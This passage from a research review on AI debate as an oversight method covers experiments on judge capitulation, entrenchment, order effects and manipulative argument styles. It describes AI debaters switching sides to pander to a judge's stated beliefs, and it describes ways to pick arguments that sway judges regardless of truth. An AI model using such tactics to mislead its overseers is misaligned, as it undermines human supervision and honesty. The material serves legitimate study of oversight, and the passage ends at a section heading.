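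The side-by-side result suggests an easy remedy, which is to show the judge both sides in a single message. With exactly the same reasoning, this cut the share of right answers that models abandoned from 45% with a follow-up to 31%. For Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, the share fell from 80% to 43%, but GPT-4o mini changed its answer more often side by side. A debate judge that reads a finished transcript once is already close to the single-message format, while one that announces its opinion after every round and then reads a reply aimed at that opinion is closer to the follow-up format.

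### One model, both failures

These results don't explain why chatbots can also be stubborn. Kumaran and colleagues made the same model either give in or dig in by changing whether it could see its own earlier answer.

Their main experiment used Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google. They asked it to choose between two latitudes for a city, for example whether Ban Pa Sak lies at 16.8 or 25.3 degrees. They then told it that another model, with a stated accuracy from 50% to 100%, had agreed with it, disagreed with it or given an answer they would not reveal. The researchers made up the other model, so they could choose its answer and accuracy freely. In half the trials Gemma's first answer stayed in the conversation, and in the other half they replaced it with "xx".

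The researchers could read Gemma's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to each answer instead of asking it. They could also remove all trace of its first answer, which is impossible with a person. When the advice contradicted that first answer, Gemma changed its answer 39.2% of the time if it could see the first one and 85.0% of the time if it couldn't.

Bayes' rule gives the confidence that a sound judge would have after the advice. If Gemma gives its first answer a probability p, and an adviser with accuracy q disagrees, its new confidence should be

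p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q]

Suppose Gemma is 80% sure the answer is 25.3 degrees, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time says 16.8. Gemma's confidence should fall to 63%, so it should keep its answer. But when Gemma's first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved its confidence an average of 2.58 times as far as it should have. In this example, Gemma's confidence would fall to 37%, and it would switch. Agreeing advice moved its confidence only 1.095 times as far as it should have.

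The formula also implies that a sound judge should switch only when the adviser is more likely than the judge to be right. Kumaran and colleagues hid Gemma's answer and measured the confidence at which it switched half the time.

| Stated accuracy of the adviser | A sound judge switches below a confidence of | Gemma switched half the time at a confidence of |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
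| 70% | 70% | 96% |

The first row shows the clearest case of capitulation in these experiments. The instructions told Gemma that its adviser was right half the time on a two-way question, which is no better than a coin flip. When the adviser disagreed, Gemma still changed most answers it held with less than 77% confidence. Some of these changes were noise, because Gemma sometimes switched even without advice when it couldn't see its first answer, but this happened in only about 12% of trials, according to the published averages.

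A debater facing such a judge could benefit from a bare statement of disagreement, even one from a source the judge knows is worthless. If the judge publishes its confidence each round, the debater can also tell when this is likely to work.

### What kind of stubbornness this is

Showing Gemma its own answer raised its confidence by about 21 percentage points, even when the advice was blank. Gemma never changed its answer in that condition. The effect also appeared in OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview.

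The researchers ruled out two simple explanations for the effect. To check whether Gemma was just copying the letter it saw, they asked it which of two numbers was even and showed it a wrong answer as its own. Averaged over the different kinds of advice, Gemma abandoned the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, but gave up its real, correct answer only 8.8% of the time. To check whether Gemma was favouring text in the prompt over its memory, they replaced the real cities with invented ones and put all the latitudes in the prompt. The effect persisted. This version of the test is closer to debate, where the transcript also puts the evidence in front of the judge.

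The even-number test suggests that stubbornness matters least when the judge can easily see it was wrong. In debate, the honest side may be able to make the judge's mistake that easy to see by narrowing the dispute to something simple enough for the judge to check.

This stubbornness differs from entrenchment in the worked model because Gemma didn't discount the evidence against its answer. After subtracting the confidence boost Gemma got from seeing its answer, Kumaran and colleagues found that it gave opposing advice 2.0 times its proper weight. It still changed its mind less often because it started out more confident.

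The distinction affects whether a longer debate can help. In the earlier example based on Sornwanee's model, an honest debater never caught up if the judge discounted opposing arguments by 20%. If the judge instead added a one-off boost of 1 to its starting point, she would still catch up, but in thirteen rounds rather than nine. Gemma's kind of stubbornness therefore delays an honest debater but doesn't stop her from catching up, provided that the boost comes only once. A judge that restates its verdict after every round might give itself a new boost each time. This experiment didn't test that, because it had only one round of advice.

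The advice also contained only an answer letter and an accuracy figure. A judge that responds too strongly to a number might still undervalue an argument it has to follow step by step. The researchers' estimate of 2.0 also assumes that the effects of the boost and the advice add together, which may not be true when confidence is already close to 100%.

### Hiding the judge's earlier verdict

If seeing its first answer makes a judge stubborn, hiding that answer could help. The table shows the average difference between Gemma's confidence in its first answer and the confidence required by Bayes' rule.

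| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 points too high | 21.0 points too high |
| Agrees | 5.1 points too high | 9.0 points too high |
| Disagrees | 30.0 points too low | 8.6 points too high |

Hiding Gemma's earlier answer from it works almost perfectly when nobody objects. But if somebody objects, hiding the answer replaces slight overconfidence with severe underconfidence, because nothing then offsets Gemma's oversensitivity to disagreement. A debate always includes an objection, so hiding the earlier verdict from a judge like Gemma could do more harm than good.

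Leaving the verdict visible is not a dependable solution either. The 8.6 points are what remains after two large errors mostly cancel, and stronger or weaker opposition would change how they cancel. The average also combines questions on which Gemma was overconfident with others on which it was underconfident. A debater who could tell these apart would know when to challenge the verdict.

Kumaran and colleagues also showed Gemma its first answer but attributed it to another model. Gemma then changed its answer 33.2% of the time, averaged over all kinds of advice, compared with 31.3% when the first answer was hidden, a difference that was not statistically significant. So the stubbornness depends on the model treating the answer as its own. A developer could remove the stubbornness by passing the earlier verdict to a fresh judge as somebody else's opinion, but this would not correct the exaggerated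 response to disagreement.

Solving that second problem requires changing how the judge sees the objection. Kim and Khashabi's side-by-side format nearly makes both changes at once, because the model reads its earlier answer and the rebuttal together as two candidates. The models abandoned fewer of their right answers in this format, but they still abandoned 31%. Some of those rebuttals were persuasive but wrong, which no format can prevent.

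### Testing for bias without an answer key

The experiments with reference answers leave out the questions debate is meant for, where nobody knows who is right. Probability theory offers a partial test that needs no answers. If a sound judge gives "cat" a probability of 70% before a debate, that probability may rise or fall during the debate, but over many debates that start at 70% it should average 70% at the end. If the judge could predict an average rise, it should already have given a higher probability. Statisticians call a quantity that behaves this way a martingale.

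One can check this by recording a judge's confidence in one of the two answers before and after many debates, then fitting a straight line:

confidence after − confidence before = α + β × confidence before + error

For a sound judge, α and β are both zero. If β is positive, high confidence tends to rise further and low confidence to fall further, as expected with entrenchment. For example, if debates that start at 70% end at 78% on average and debates that start at 30% end at 22%, β is 0.4. If they end at 62% and 38% instead, β is −0.4, and the judge is giving up its earlier opinions too easily.

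Gemma would fail this test when it saw its own answer and received no advice. Its confidence in that answer rose by about 21 points without new evidence, and anyone who knew the answer could have predicted the direction of the change.

The test makes sense only if the evidence arrives as the judge would expect. *Jagged Judges* presented only objections to the verdict, without telling the judge it would do so. Even a reasonable judge might have lost confidence on average, because it was misled about why the objections appeared. A debate judge knows in advance that one side will attack whatever it believes, so an average loss of confidence could not be justified in the same way.

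Noise in the confidence readings can also make β negative. A judge whose reading happens to be too high before the debate will probably give a lower one afterwards, even if its opinion hasn't changed. So a developer would need to average several readings before concluding that a judge gives in.

An unsound judge can also pass the test. If a judge ignores every debate, its confidence never changes, so α and β are both zero even though it is completely entrenched. If a judge is both stubborn and oversensitive, as Gemma was when it saw its own answer, the two errors can cancel in β, as they did in Gemma's average confidence.

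## Debates staged before model judges

Researchers have also staged full debates by prompting existing language models to argue both sides before a model judge, without training the debaters on the verdicts. These debaters rely on the persuasive habits they already have, so the experiments are better for finding a judge's weaknesses than for measuring how far a debater trained to win could exploit them.

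### Choosing the judge's side

The worked model predicted that debaters free to choose their answer would defend whatever an entrenched judge already believed. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested whether AI debaters do something similar when given a little information about the judge. Most of their questions were short moral dilemmas, such as whether a personal trainer should claim more certifications than he has.

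The researchers first established the beliefs of four models: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model answered each of 300 questions five times, and its most common answer to a question counted as its belief. The researchers then reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model changed its answer, which left 145.

Next the researchers told a model that it was about to debate one of these questions, described the judge, and asked which side it wanted to defend. They had written each description to conflict with the model's belief. For example, a model that put duty above retribution would face a vindictive judge who favored vigilante justice. All four models frequently abandoned their own view and chose the judge's. They rarely abandoned it when the researchers didn't describe the judge, and the difference was far too large to be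 due to chance.

Prendergast's worker does the same thing when he repeats a remark he overheard from his supervisor. He does it for a bonus, whereas a short description and an instruction to convince the judge were enough to make these models do it. Because of that instruction, a switch means that the model predicted agreement would be persuasive and argued against its own view, not that its view had changed.

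Having an opponent did not reliably discourage the models from switching sides. The researchers also ran consultancies, in which a single AI system argues for an answer and the judge questions it. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often in consultancy, where they had no opponent, but the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate.

The debaters were also wrong about their judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which never saw the description and was instructed to be objective. The experiment therefore can't show whether taking the judge's side wins more debates, a question that Carro and colleagues leave open. It also can't show whether switching led the debaters away from the truth, because the questions are subjective and have no answer key against which to measure accuracy.

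### The advantage of speaking second

In the sequential version, each debater made three statements of about 200 words. Each pair of models held 290 debates. The second speaker won significantly more than half the debates in five of the six pairings, all except o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash. With an unbiased judge, the second speaker would win 163 or more of 290 debates only about 2% of the time, so a test of this size can detect an advantage as small as 56% to 44%.

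This looks like an advantage from speaking last, but it could also come from how the sides were assigned. The first speaker chose its side after reading about the judge, and the second had to take the other side. Since models often chose against their own beliefs, first speakers must often have defended positions that models tend to reject, and the judge was also a model. Suppose both debaters and the judge think the trainer should be honest about his certifications. If the first speaker defends lying to please an unscrupulous judge who doesn't exist, the second speaker will probably win even if the speaking order is reversed.

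The researchers reran each debate with the other model going first. This gives both models the same opportunities but doesn't balance the two sides, because the other model may pick the same unpopular side when it goes first.

The simultaneous debates avoided both problems because neither debater got an extra reply, each model argued both sides of every question, and the judge read every debate in both orders. The table gives the debaters' Elo ratings in the two formats. On the Elo scale, which comes from chess, a player with a 100-point lead is expected to win 64% of the time.

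| Debater | Sequential | Simultaneous |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 107.6 | 110.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o | −59.8 | −35.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −53.8 | −88.3 |

The format made little difference to the two strongest debaters, but GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash swapped the bottom two places. If these ratings were used as rewards, sequential turns would favour one weak debater over another partly for reasons unrelated to its arguments.

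These results are compatible with Kenton and colleagues' finding that the format made no significant difference to accuracy on questions with right answers. A small advantage from speaking last does no harm when one side has a much better case, but it can decide a dilemma when the two cases are about equally good.

Model judges seem to be more sensitive to order when the choice is close. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 13 models judge pairs of chatbot answers, once in each order. When the answers came from six models of very different ability, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave conflicting verdicts on 7% of pairs. When a single model had written all the answers, it did so on 25%, and it was the most consistent of the 13. For the chat version of GPT-5, the figure rose from 14% to 44%. Some of these conflicts are random variation, since a model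 can give different verdicts on the same text.

Simultaneous turns don't remove this kind of order effect, so the judge also needs to read both orders.

### Arguing for what one believes

In the simultaneous debates, all four models had higher Elo ratings when they defended the side they believed. Carro and colleagues count this as support for debate's premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They use "lying" to mean arguing for something one believes is false, even if it is true.

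The judge's own opinions could explain the same result. For each question, the researchers measured the share of verdicts that went to the side the judge picked more often. The last column below gives the share calculated for a judge that tossed a coin every time.

| Format | Verdicts per question | Share for the judge's usual side | Coin-tossing judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 8 | 77.7% | 64% |
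| Sequential debate | 12 | 85.9% | 61% |
| Simultaneous debate | 24 | 84.5% | 58% |

In the simultaneous debates, the judge chose the same side about 20 times out of 24, even though the debaters, their sides and their order varied. The researchers infer that the judge's prior beliefs substantially influenced its decisions. If the judge shared the debaters' beliefs, a debater arguing for its own belief was also arguing for the judge's.

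A second test makes this more plausible. The researchers gave GPT-5 pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, one supporting the model's belief and one opposing it. GPT-5 tended to rate the opposing argument as clearer, more relevant and better supported. Yet the models won more often with the arguments that GPT-5 rated lower.

An entrenched judge would produce this pattern because it would reject a well-made case for a conclusion it disagreed with. A sound judge would also produce it if the side that models believe in really is stronger and can be defended with simpler arguments. The experiment had no answer key, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. It does show that a debater's wins may depend more on which side it had than on how well it argued.

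The judge was less consistent in consultancy, where it heard only one side. Consultancy also had fewer verdicts, which should have raised its measured consistency, so the gap is probably real. An opponent seems to make it harder for an advocate to move the judge off the side it usually picks, which helps if that side is right and hurts if it is wrong.

### When the right answer is known

Researchers can use questions with known answers to check whether steadier verdicts are also more accurate. In the reading-comprehension debates that Khan and colleagues ran in 2024, the judge chose between two answers to a question about a story that only the debaters could read. As the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, then OpenAI's leading model, was right 48% of the time with no help, 54% with a consultant and 76% with a debate. When it could read the story, it was right 92.5% of the time.

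The 48% is no better than guessing, so the judge had almost no initial verdict to hold on to. The experiment therefore tests how a judge handles persuasion but reveals little about entrenchment. Consultancy did poorly because each consultant argued for the right answer in only half the cases, so a judge that always believed the consultant would score exactly 50%.

The researchers also made the debaters more persuasive without training them. For each turn, a debater wrote up to 16 drafts, and another model, which couldn't see the story either, picked the one most likely to persuade the judge. This raised the judge's accuracy in debate and lowered it in consultancy. Selecting for persuasiveness helped the debater with the right answer more than its opponent, but it should have helped both about equally if pressure had been the best way to win.

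The order swaps and word limits contributed to this by countering the judge's strong biases towards arguments in certain positions and towards longer ones. The debaters also had a tool that marked a quotation as verified if it matched the story, which helped because the judge was told to trust only verified quotations. Khan and colleagues expect that without the tool, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a version of the story in which that answer was right.

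The judge couldn't see the story, so some of the improvement may have come from the judge learning what was in it. Kenton and colleagues found smaller benefits on tasks where the judge had all the information and lacked only ability. Later work has concentrated on this harder case, which is closer to a person supervising a more capable system.

### Checking an objection or taking its word

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, gave the judge everything the debaters could see. One model, the proposer, solved a problem. The critic, a second copy of the same model, decided whether it agreed with the solution, and the two then argued their positions. A weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. For comparison, they used consultancy,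 in which the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

They scored the judge by macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones. They also reviewed a selection of transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict, and recorded whether it had worked through the problem itself or only summarised what it read.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy, in points | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
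|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped the first three pairings, though the first pairing's gain fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge a simpler prompt. The last two gains are indistinguishable from zero.

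Macro-F1 rewards a judge for spreading its verdicts between the two options, even at random. If 70% of solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything scores 41%, while one that tosses a coin scores 48%. Consultancy pushes judges towards approving everything, so debate might raise the score just by making them less agreeable. But in the three pairings where debate helped, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often without rejecting many more correct ones, whereas judges that had only become stricter would have rejected more of both.

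The last two rows show what can go wrong. When gpt-oss-20B heard only the proposer, it usually checked the solution. Once a critic appeared, it mostly reported that the critic disagreed and treated the disagreement as testimony. Giving way to an objection without checking it is capitulation, although here, unlike in the one-sided experiments, the judge had not yet given a verdict.

The evidence that checking causes the gains is weaker than it looks in the table. In the two pairings where debate didn't help, the critic was also no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, so even a judge that checked carefully would have had little to learn from it. Elasky and colleagues treat a better critic and a judge that checks as necessary conditions. They can't separate the effects of the two, because they had only five pairings and the conditions held or failed together in every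 one.

In the successful pairings, the judge's score also came within three points of the critic's. A judge that simply copied the critic would match it too. Whether the judge copies the critic or tests its objections matters once the critic stops being honest. As an invented example, suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and an honest critic is right 90% of the time about both correct and incorrect solutions. One judge accepts whatever the critic concludes, while another tests each objection and is right 80% of the time.

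| Critic | Judge that takes its word | Judge that tests objections |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, right 90% of the time | 90% right | 90% right |
| Objects to every solution | 30% right | 80% right |

Measuring accuracy in an experiment with honest critics would not distinguish these two judges. The critics in this study were free to agree, and nobody assigned them a side or rewarded them for winning. In debate as Irving and colleagues designed it, the critic is rewarded for persuading the judge, so a judge that accepts whatever it says would train it to object to everything.

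The critic's first statement produced almost all the benefit. When the researchers removed the later rebuttals, the judge gave the same verdict in 94–99% of the debates in the successful pairings. In the first pairing, replacing the critic with a second consultant did not close the gap, so the benefit did not come merely from giving the judge more text. Further argument from prompted debaters therefore neither pressured these judges into giving in nor corrected their mistakes, and a developer could save money by asking for one independent critique. Debaters that had learned to use their later turns for pressure might give a different result.

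### What a check can miss

A judge that checks claims can still choose one that doesn't help settle the question. Suppose the judge of the cat-and-dog photograph can verify only one statement. Bob says there is grass in the picture. The judge confirms this, concludes that Bob is reliable and rules for "dog", although a photograph of a cat could also show grass.

Checking can also hurt an honest debater. If Alice says the cat has a bright green eye and the check shows it is dull green, the judge may reject her whole case over a detail that doesn't matter. In both examples, the check gives a correct result and the judge draws the wrong conclusion from it. A few checks could therefore make a judge less accurate than none, until it has enough to check the statements on which the answer depends.

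The quotation tool that Khan and colleagues used has the same limitation. It confirms that a quotation appears in the story, but the judge still has to decide whether it supports the answer. A debater with a weak case would benefit from filling it with genuine quotations that prove little.

The narrowing game in the proofs of honest debate avoids this problem because its rules make the whole answer depend on the step that the judge checks. In a free-form debate, the judge has to work out which claim the argument depends on.

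### Judges that talk each other round

Judges can also influence one another. Feng and colleagues tested ChatEval, a system in which copies of one model discuss two answers before each gives its judgement. In their test, the copies played a critic, a psychologist and a scientist. They deliberate as judges rather than compete as debaters, so no copy gains by exposing a mistake. The table shows how often swapping the order of the two answers led to a conflicting verdict.

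| Model | Answers compared | Judging alone | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Very different in quality | 12.9% | 33.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | Similar in quality | 38.6% | 65.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | Very different in quality | 18.0% | 26.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | Similar in quality | 64.9% | 51.8% |

Discussion made the verdicts less stable in three cases out of four. The one improvement is doubtful, because the lone judge in that comparison gave its verdict without explaining it. When the same model explained its verdicts, they conflicted on 41.3% of pairs, a lower rate than with discussion. Shortening the discussion, changing the roles and having the judges speak simultaneously each still gave less stable verdicts than no discussion. When three different models voted without discussion, their verdicts were slightly more stable than those of the best member alone.

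In one transcript, three judges compared two answers about tektites, a natural glass that forms when a meteorite strikes. The better answer linked some tektites to the Chicxulub impact. The first judge wrongly said there was no scientific evidence for this and called the answer factually flawed, and the other two accepted the claim. The psychologist added that the worse answer suited the way people learn, and the scientist suggested a small refinement to that answer. In the second round all three repeated their positions, and the group chose the worse answer.

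According to Feng and colleagues, the first judge's confident, technical tone made a falsehood persuasive, and the other judges then built their reasons around its early verdict. In debate terms, the group took a claim on trust and then became entrenched. The second and third judges had no earlier verdict to abandon, but like gpt-oss-20B, they failed to check the claim. After the first round, each of them could also see its own stated opinion, which made Gemma less likely to change its answer in the experiments of Kumaran and colleagues.

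This first-speaker advantage contrasts with the moral dilemmas, where the second speaker won. The judge of those dilemmas gave one verdict after reading the finished debate, while the ChatEval judges committed to opinions as they went along. Asking the judge for an opinion after every statement may therefore shift the advantage from the last speaker to the first.

The researchers chose this single transcript to illustrate the problem and did not count how often it occurs. An opposing debater would have earned its reward by defending the link to Chicxulub. The judge would then have heard two confident, contradictory claims about tektites and had to look for evidence to choose between them.

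## Debates and trials before human judges

Human judges often have an opinion on a disputed question before the debate starts, so entrenchment is an obvious danger. The judges in Michael and colleagues' study could show little of it because they knew nothing about the stories in dispute. Debates about facts on which people already disagree are more relevant to entrenchment, as are mock trials.

### Correcting a wrong first verdict

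Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of it. These people judged factual claims about the disease, such as the claim that home-made cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. Each judge first said whether they thought a claim was true and how confident they were. They then questioned either two copies of GPT-4o that argued opposite sides for three rounds, or a single copy that argued for one side, which was the correct one half the time. The judges completed 448 sessions of each kind.

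| Judges | Accuracy before debate | After debate | Before single adviser | After single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Judges ended up 10 percentage points more accurate after a debate than after hearing the single adviser. This gap was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for sceptics, though the sceptics' gap could easily be chance (p = 0.2). Compared with their own first verdicts, both groups gained about 7 points from a debate. The abstract by Rahman and colleagues can make it sound as if the sceptics resisted correction, because it reports the two gaps as improvements for mainstream judges and for sceptics who began wrong. The sceptics in fact started out almost as accurate as the mainstream judges.

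The groups differed mainly in how easily they gave in to a single adviser. When the adviser argued against a correct verdict, mainstream judges gave in 61% of the time and sceptical judges 39%. Mainstream judges may have been more willing to trust an adviser that cited scientific sources, but the experiment didn't test this. The results give little reason to think that sceptics are harder to correct in a debate.

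Whether individual verdicts changed is more informative about entrenchment. The next table combines both groups. Its first row follows from the published accuracy figures and the share of judges who changed their answer.

| What the judge heard | Wrong verdicts corrected | Right verdicts abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| A debate | 45% | 15% |
| One adviser arguing against the verdict | 75% | 51% |
| One adviser arguing for the verdict | 19% | 10% |

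A lone adviser arguing for the truth corrected three quarters of the wrong verdicts it opposed, while debates corrected fewer than half. In a debate, someone also defends the judge's initial verdict, which often preserved wrong verdicts but also preserved most of the right ones. Wrong verdicts were three times as likely to change as right ones in a debate, compared with one and a half times as likely when a lone adviser opposed them. At these rates, debate helps judges who start out less than about 75% accurate and makes more accurate judges worse. The rates would probably be different for easier claims.

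How confident the judges were at the start also affected whether a debate could correct them.

| Confidence in the first verdict | Wrong verdicts corrected by debate | Right verdicts abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| Low (0–40) | 62% | 12% |
| Moderate (40–70) | 50% | 20% |
| Strong (70–100) | 33% | 13% |

The published percentages suggest that the low-confidence row covers only about 60 debates, so comparing the other two rows is more reliable. Strongly confident judges changed both their right and their wrong verdicts about a third less often than moderately confident judges did, so they were no better at recognising when they should change their minds. Their confidence did have some basis, since about 70% of their first verdicts were right, compared with 56% for moderately confident judges.

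This pattern looks like entrenchment, but strong initial confidence could produce it even in a judge who weighs arguments correctly. To tell which explanation is right, a researcher would need to measure how strong the arguments were, perhaps by showing the same debates to people who had no opinion on the claims.

Judges were still overconfident after debates, though less so than after consulting one adviser. Their Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Lower scores are better, and always reporting 50% confidence would score 0.25.

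Rahman and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge the claims while playing each human participant, using that person's background and beliefs. These imitation judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the judge's beliefs and 77.3% when they didn't. The debaters had assigned sides, so they could adapt their arguments to the judge but couldn't switch to the answer it already favoured, unlike the models in the experiment by Carro and colleagues, which did switch.

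### Seeing the AI's answer first

A judge can also take an initial verdict from the system it is supposed to check. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) begins by re-examining a 2022 experiment in which Bowman and colleagues asked people to answer difficult questions with the help of a language model. People using the model did better than either the people or the model alone, which seemed to show that they could catch its mistakes by questioning it.

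A less encouraging explanation, which Recchia and colleagues suggest, is that many participants gave their own answer when they already knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. In the transcripts, people who answered factual questions correctly had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly, and people who sent none did best.

This strategy can produce a large improvement without any oversight. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 four-way questions and guesses the rest, for an expected score of 55. The model gets 65% right on every kind of question. If the person uses the model's answers for the 60 questions they don't know, they score 79 without catching any of its mistakes on those questions. Once the model can correctly answer every question the person can, the two together score no higher than the model alone.

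The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because harder questions could lead people to send more messages and make more mistakes. The pattern also didn't appear on questions about long stories, but few participants could have known those answers in advance.

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments using two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. In the first, 192 people could chat with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which alone was right 75% of the time. People who only chatted with it were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model. Those who also read the model's arguments for both answers, a kind of one-turn debate, were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model's score. Seeing both sides may have helped a little, but people would have done at least as well by trusting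 the model.

In the main experiment, 106 freelance workers each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. They stated a probability for each answer, read GPT-4's answer and explanation, and revised their probability. After about 20 minutes of online research, they revised it again. Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research. All the workers were told that GPT-4 was right most of the time but not always.

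GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Participants' final accuracy was 73% with the research guide and 74% without it, so again neither group did better than it would have by accepting every GPT-4 answer. On average, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. Many who found no evidence against the answer took that as confirmation. One wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

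A sound judge's research should, on average over many questions, lower its confidence in wrong answers, even though it can be reasonable to gain confidence after searching for objections and finding none. These participants instead resembled the people in Rabin and Schrag's model of confirmation bias. However, this average comes from only twelve questions that GPT-4 got wrong, and a web search may have been misleading on some of them. Experts also thought only 39% of the guide's suggestions on those questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

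Both groups saw GPT-4's answer before doing any research, so the experiment can't show how much the early exposure harmed them. Measuring that harm would require a third group that did its research before seeing the answer.

Recchia and colleagues did not test debates with several turns, and they caution that their results provide little evidence about more sophisticated oversight methods. An opposing debater might have supplied the contrary evidence that their participants failed to find. But hiding the AI's answer before a debate might not be enough to keep the judge neutral, because people who trust a system may guess what it would say. The open debates of Kenton and colleagues create a similar risk, because a judge that learns which debater is defending the model's own answer may lean towards that side before hearing any arguments.

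### Winning through style

The judges in these experiments could be stubborn or deferential, but nobody had designed the arguments to exploit those tendencies. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) did so in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They had language models debate which of two suspects was guilty in each of four short detective stories. The innocent suspect was the one readers of the story had most often accused. Each side described the events, argued its case and gave a rebuttal. The judges never saw the original story.

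Liu and colleagues then rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal in one of four styles:

- Anchoring: the debater keeps returning to one fact from its opening and treats it as the standard for judging everything else.
- Fallacy: it relies on a logical error, such as drawing a broad conclusion from a single incident.
- Jargon: it describes ordinary evidence in technical or legal language.
- Verbosity: it makes a longer case by adding another reason and more supporting facts.

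Liu and colleagues made 64 manipulated debates and kept four unmanipulated ones. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate and received a small bonus for naming the real culprit. The manipulations moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Because they applied each style equally often to the true and the false accusation, this shift measures the effect of the style rather than of being right.

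The shift is about 0.37 on a log-odds scale. This is close to the 0.4 used for a single challenge in the worked model, but here it describes how a group of people divided, not how far one person's belief moved. The truth advantage in these debates was close to zero, so a shift of this size could easily decide a verdict. Judges named the culprit about 51% of the time whether or not the debate was manipulated.

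None of the four styles had a statistically significant effect by itself. The estimates ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, and there isn't enough data to tell whether they differ. Verbosity is also a poor test of whether length alone puts pressure on a judge, because the longer version contained an extra reason, so even a sound judge might properly have found it more convincing.

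The way the debates were selected probably makes the average effect larger. Before showing a manipulated debate to people, Liu and colleagues tested it on six language models. They kept it only if at least one model changed its verdict towards the manipulated side and none changed the other way. Otherwise, they generated a new version. The 8.6 points therefore apply to manipulations that had already worked on a model. A debater might use the same procedure to find arguments that sway people without first testing them on people.

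Liu and colleagues left the opposing debater's speeches exactly as they were in the unmanipulated version, so the opponent couldn't point out that the jargon added nothing or that the argument rested on a fallacy. The experiment therefore left out the rebuttals that are supposed to protect the judge in a debate. The researchers also didn't test debates in which both sides used manipulative styles, so it is unclear whether the effects would cancel out.

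An opponent who exposed the manipulation might reduce its effect. The 88 participants who could later identify the manipulated side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But participants were asked to identify that side after giving their verdict, and may have been more willing to call a side manipulative if they had already rejected it. Recognising the manipulation didn't make them more accurate, because the manipulated side was right half the time. A judge who rejects a side just because its style seems suspicious will therefore sometimes reject the correct answer.

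Concrete evidence may be a better guide. In a story about a stolen diamond necklace, the culprit wore pointed heels that left marks in the carpet. Among participants who explained their verdict, 29 of the 34 who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the 16 who relied on something else. Many of the others suspected a colonel because his baggy suit had pockets large enough to hide the necklace. But in a story about a missing football player, people who cited physical evidence were slightly less accurate than those who didn't.

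### An advantage for the first speaker?

When models judged the moral debates run by Carro and colleagues, the second speaker usually won. People judging the detective debates seemed to prefer the first speaker. They were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second.

Liu and colleagues interpret this as an order effect, but each suspect's accuser always spoke in the same position. The true accusation came first in two stories and second in the other two, and those last two stories may have been harder. To rule this out, they would have had to swap the speakers within each story.

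In the unmanipulated debates, people chose the first speaker 75% of the time in the two stories where that speaker was right and 68% of the time in the other two. The six language models judged the same four debates and chose the first speaker in only 9 of 24 verdicts. This suggests that people and models may respond differently to speaking order, although four debates are too few to establish it. A developer who used model judges to choose a speaking order for human judges could favour the wrong side.

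The order also complicates the results on style, as the following figures show.

| Side using a manipulative style | Judges who chose the first speaker |
|---|---|
| Neither | 71% |
| First speaker | 67% |
| Second speaker | 50% |

The 8.6-point estimate is half the difference between the last two rows. Compared with the unmanipulated debates, the manipulative styles appear to have helped only the second speaker. Only 72 people judged unmanipulated debates, though, so the 71% figure could be off by about 10 points in either direction, and the first speaker may have benefited too.

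### The last word in court

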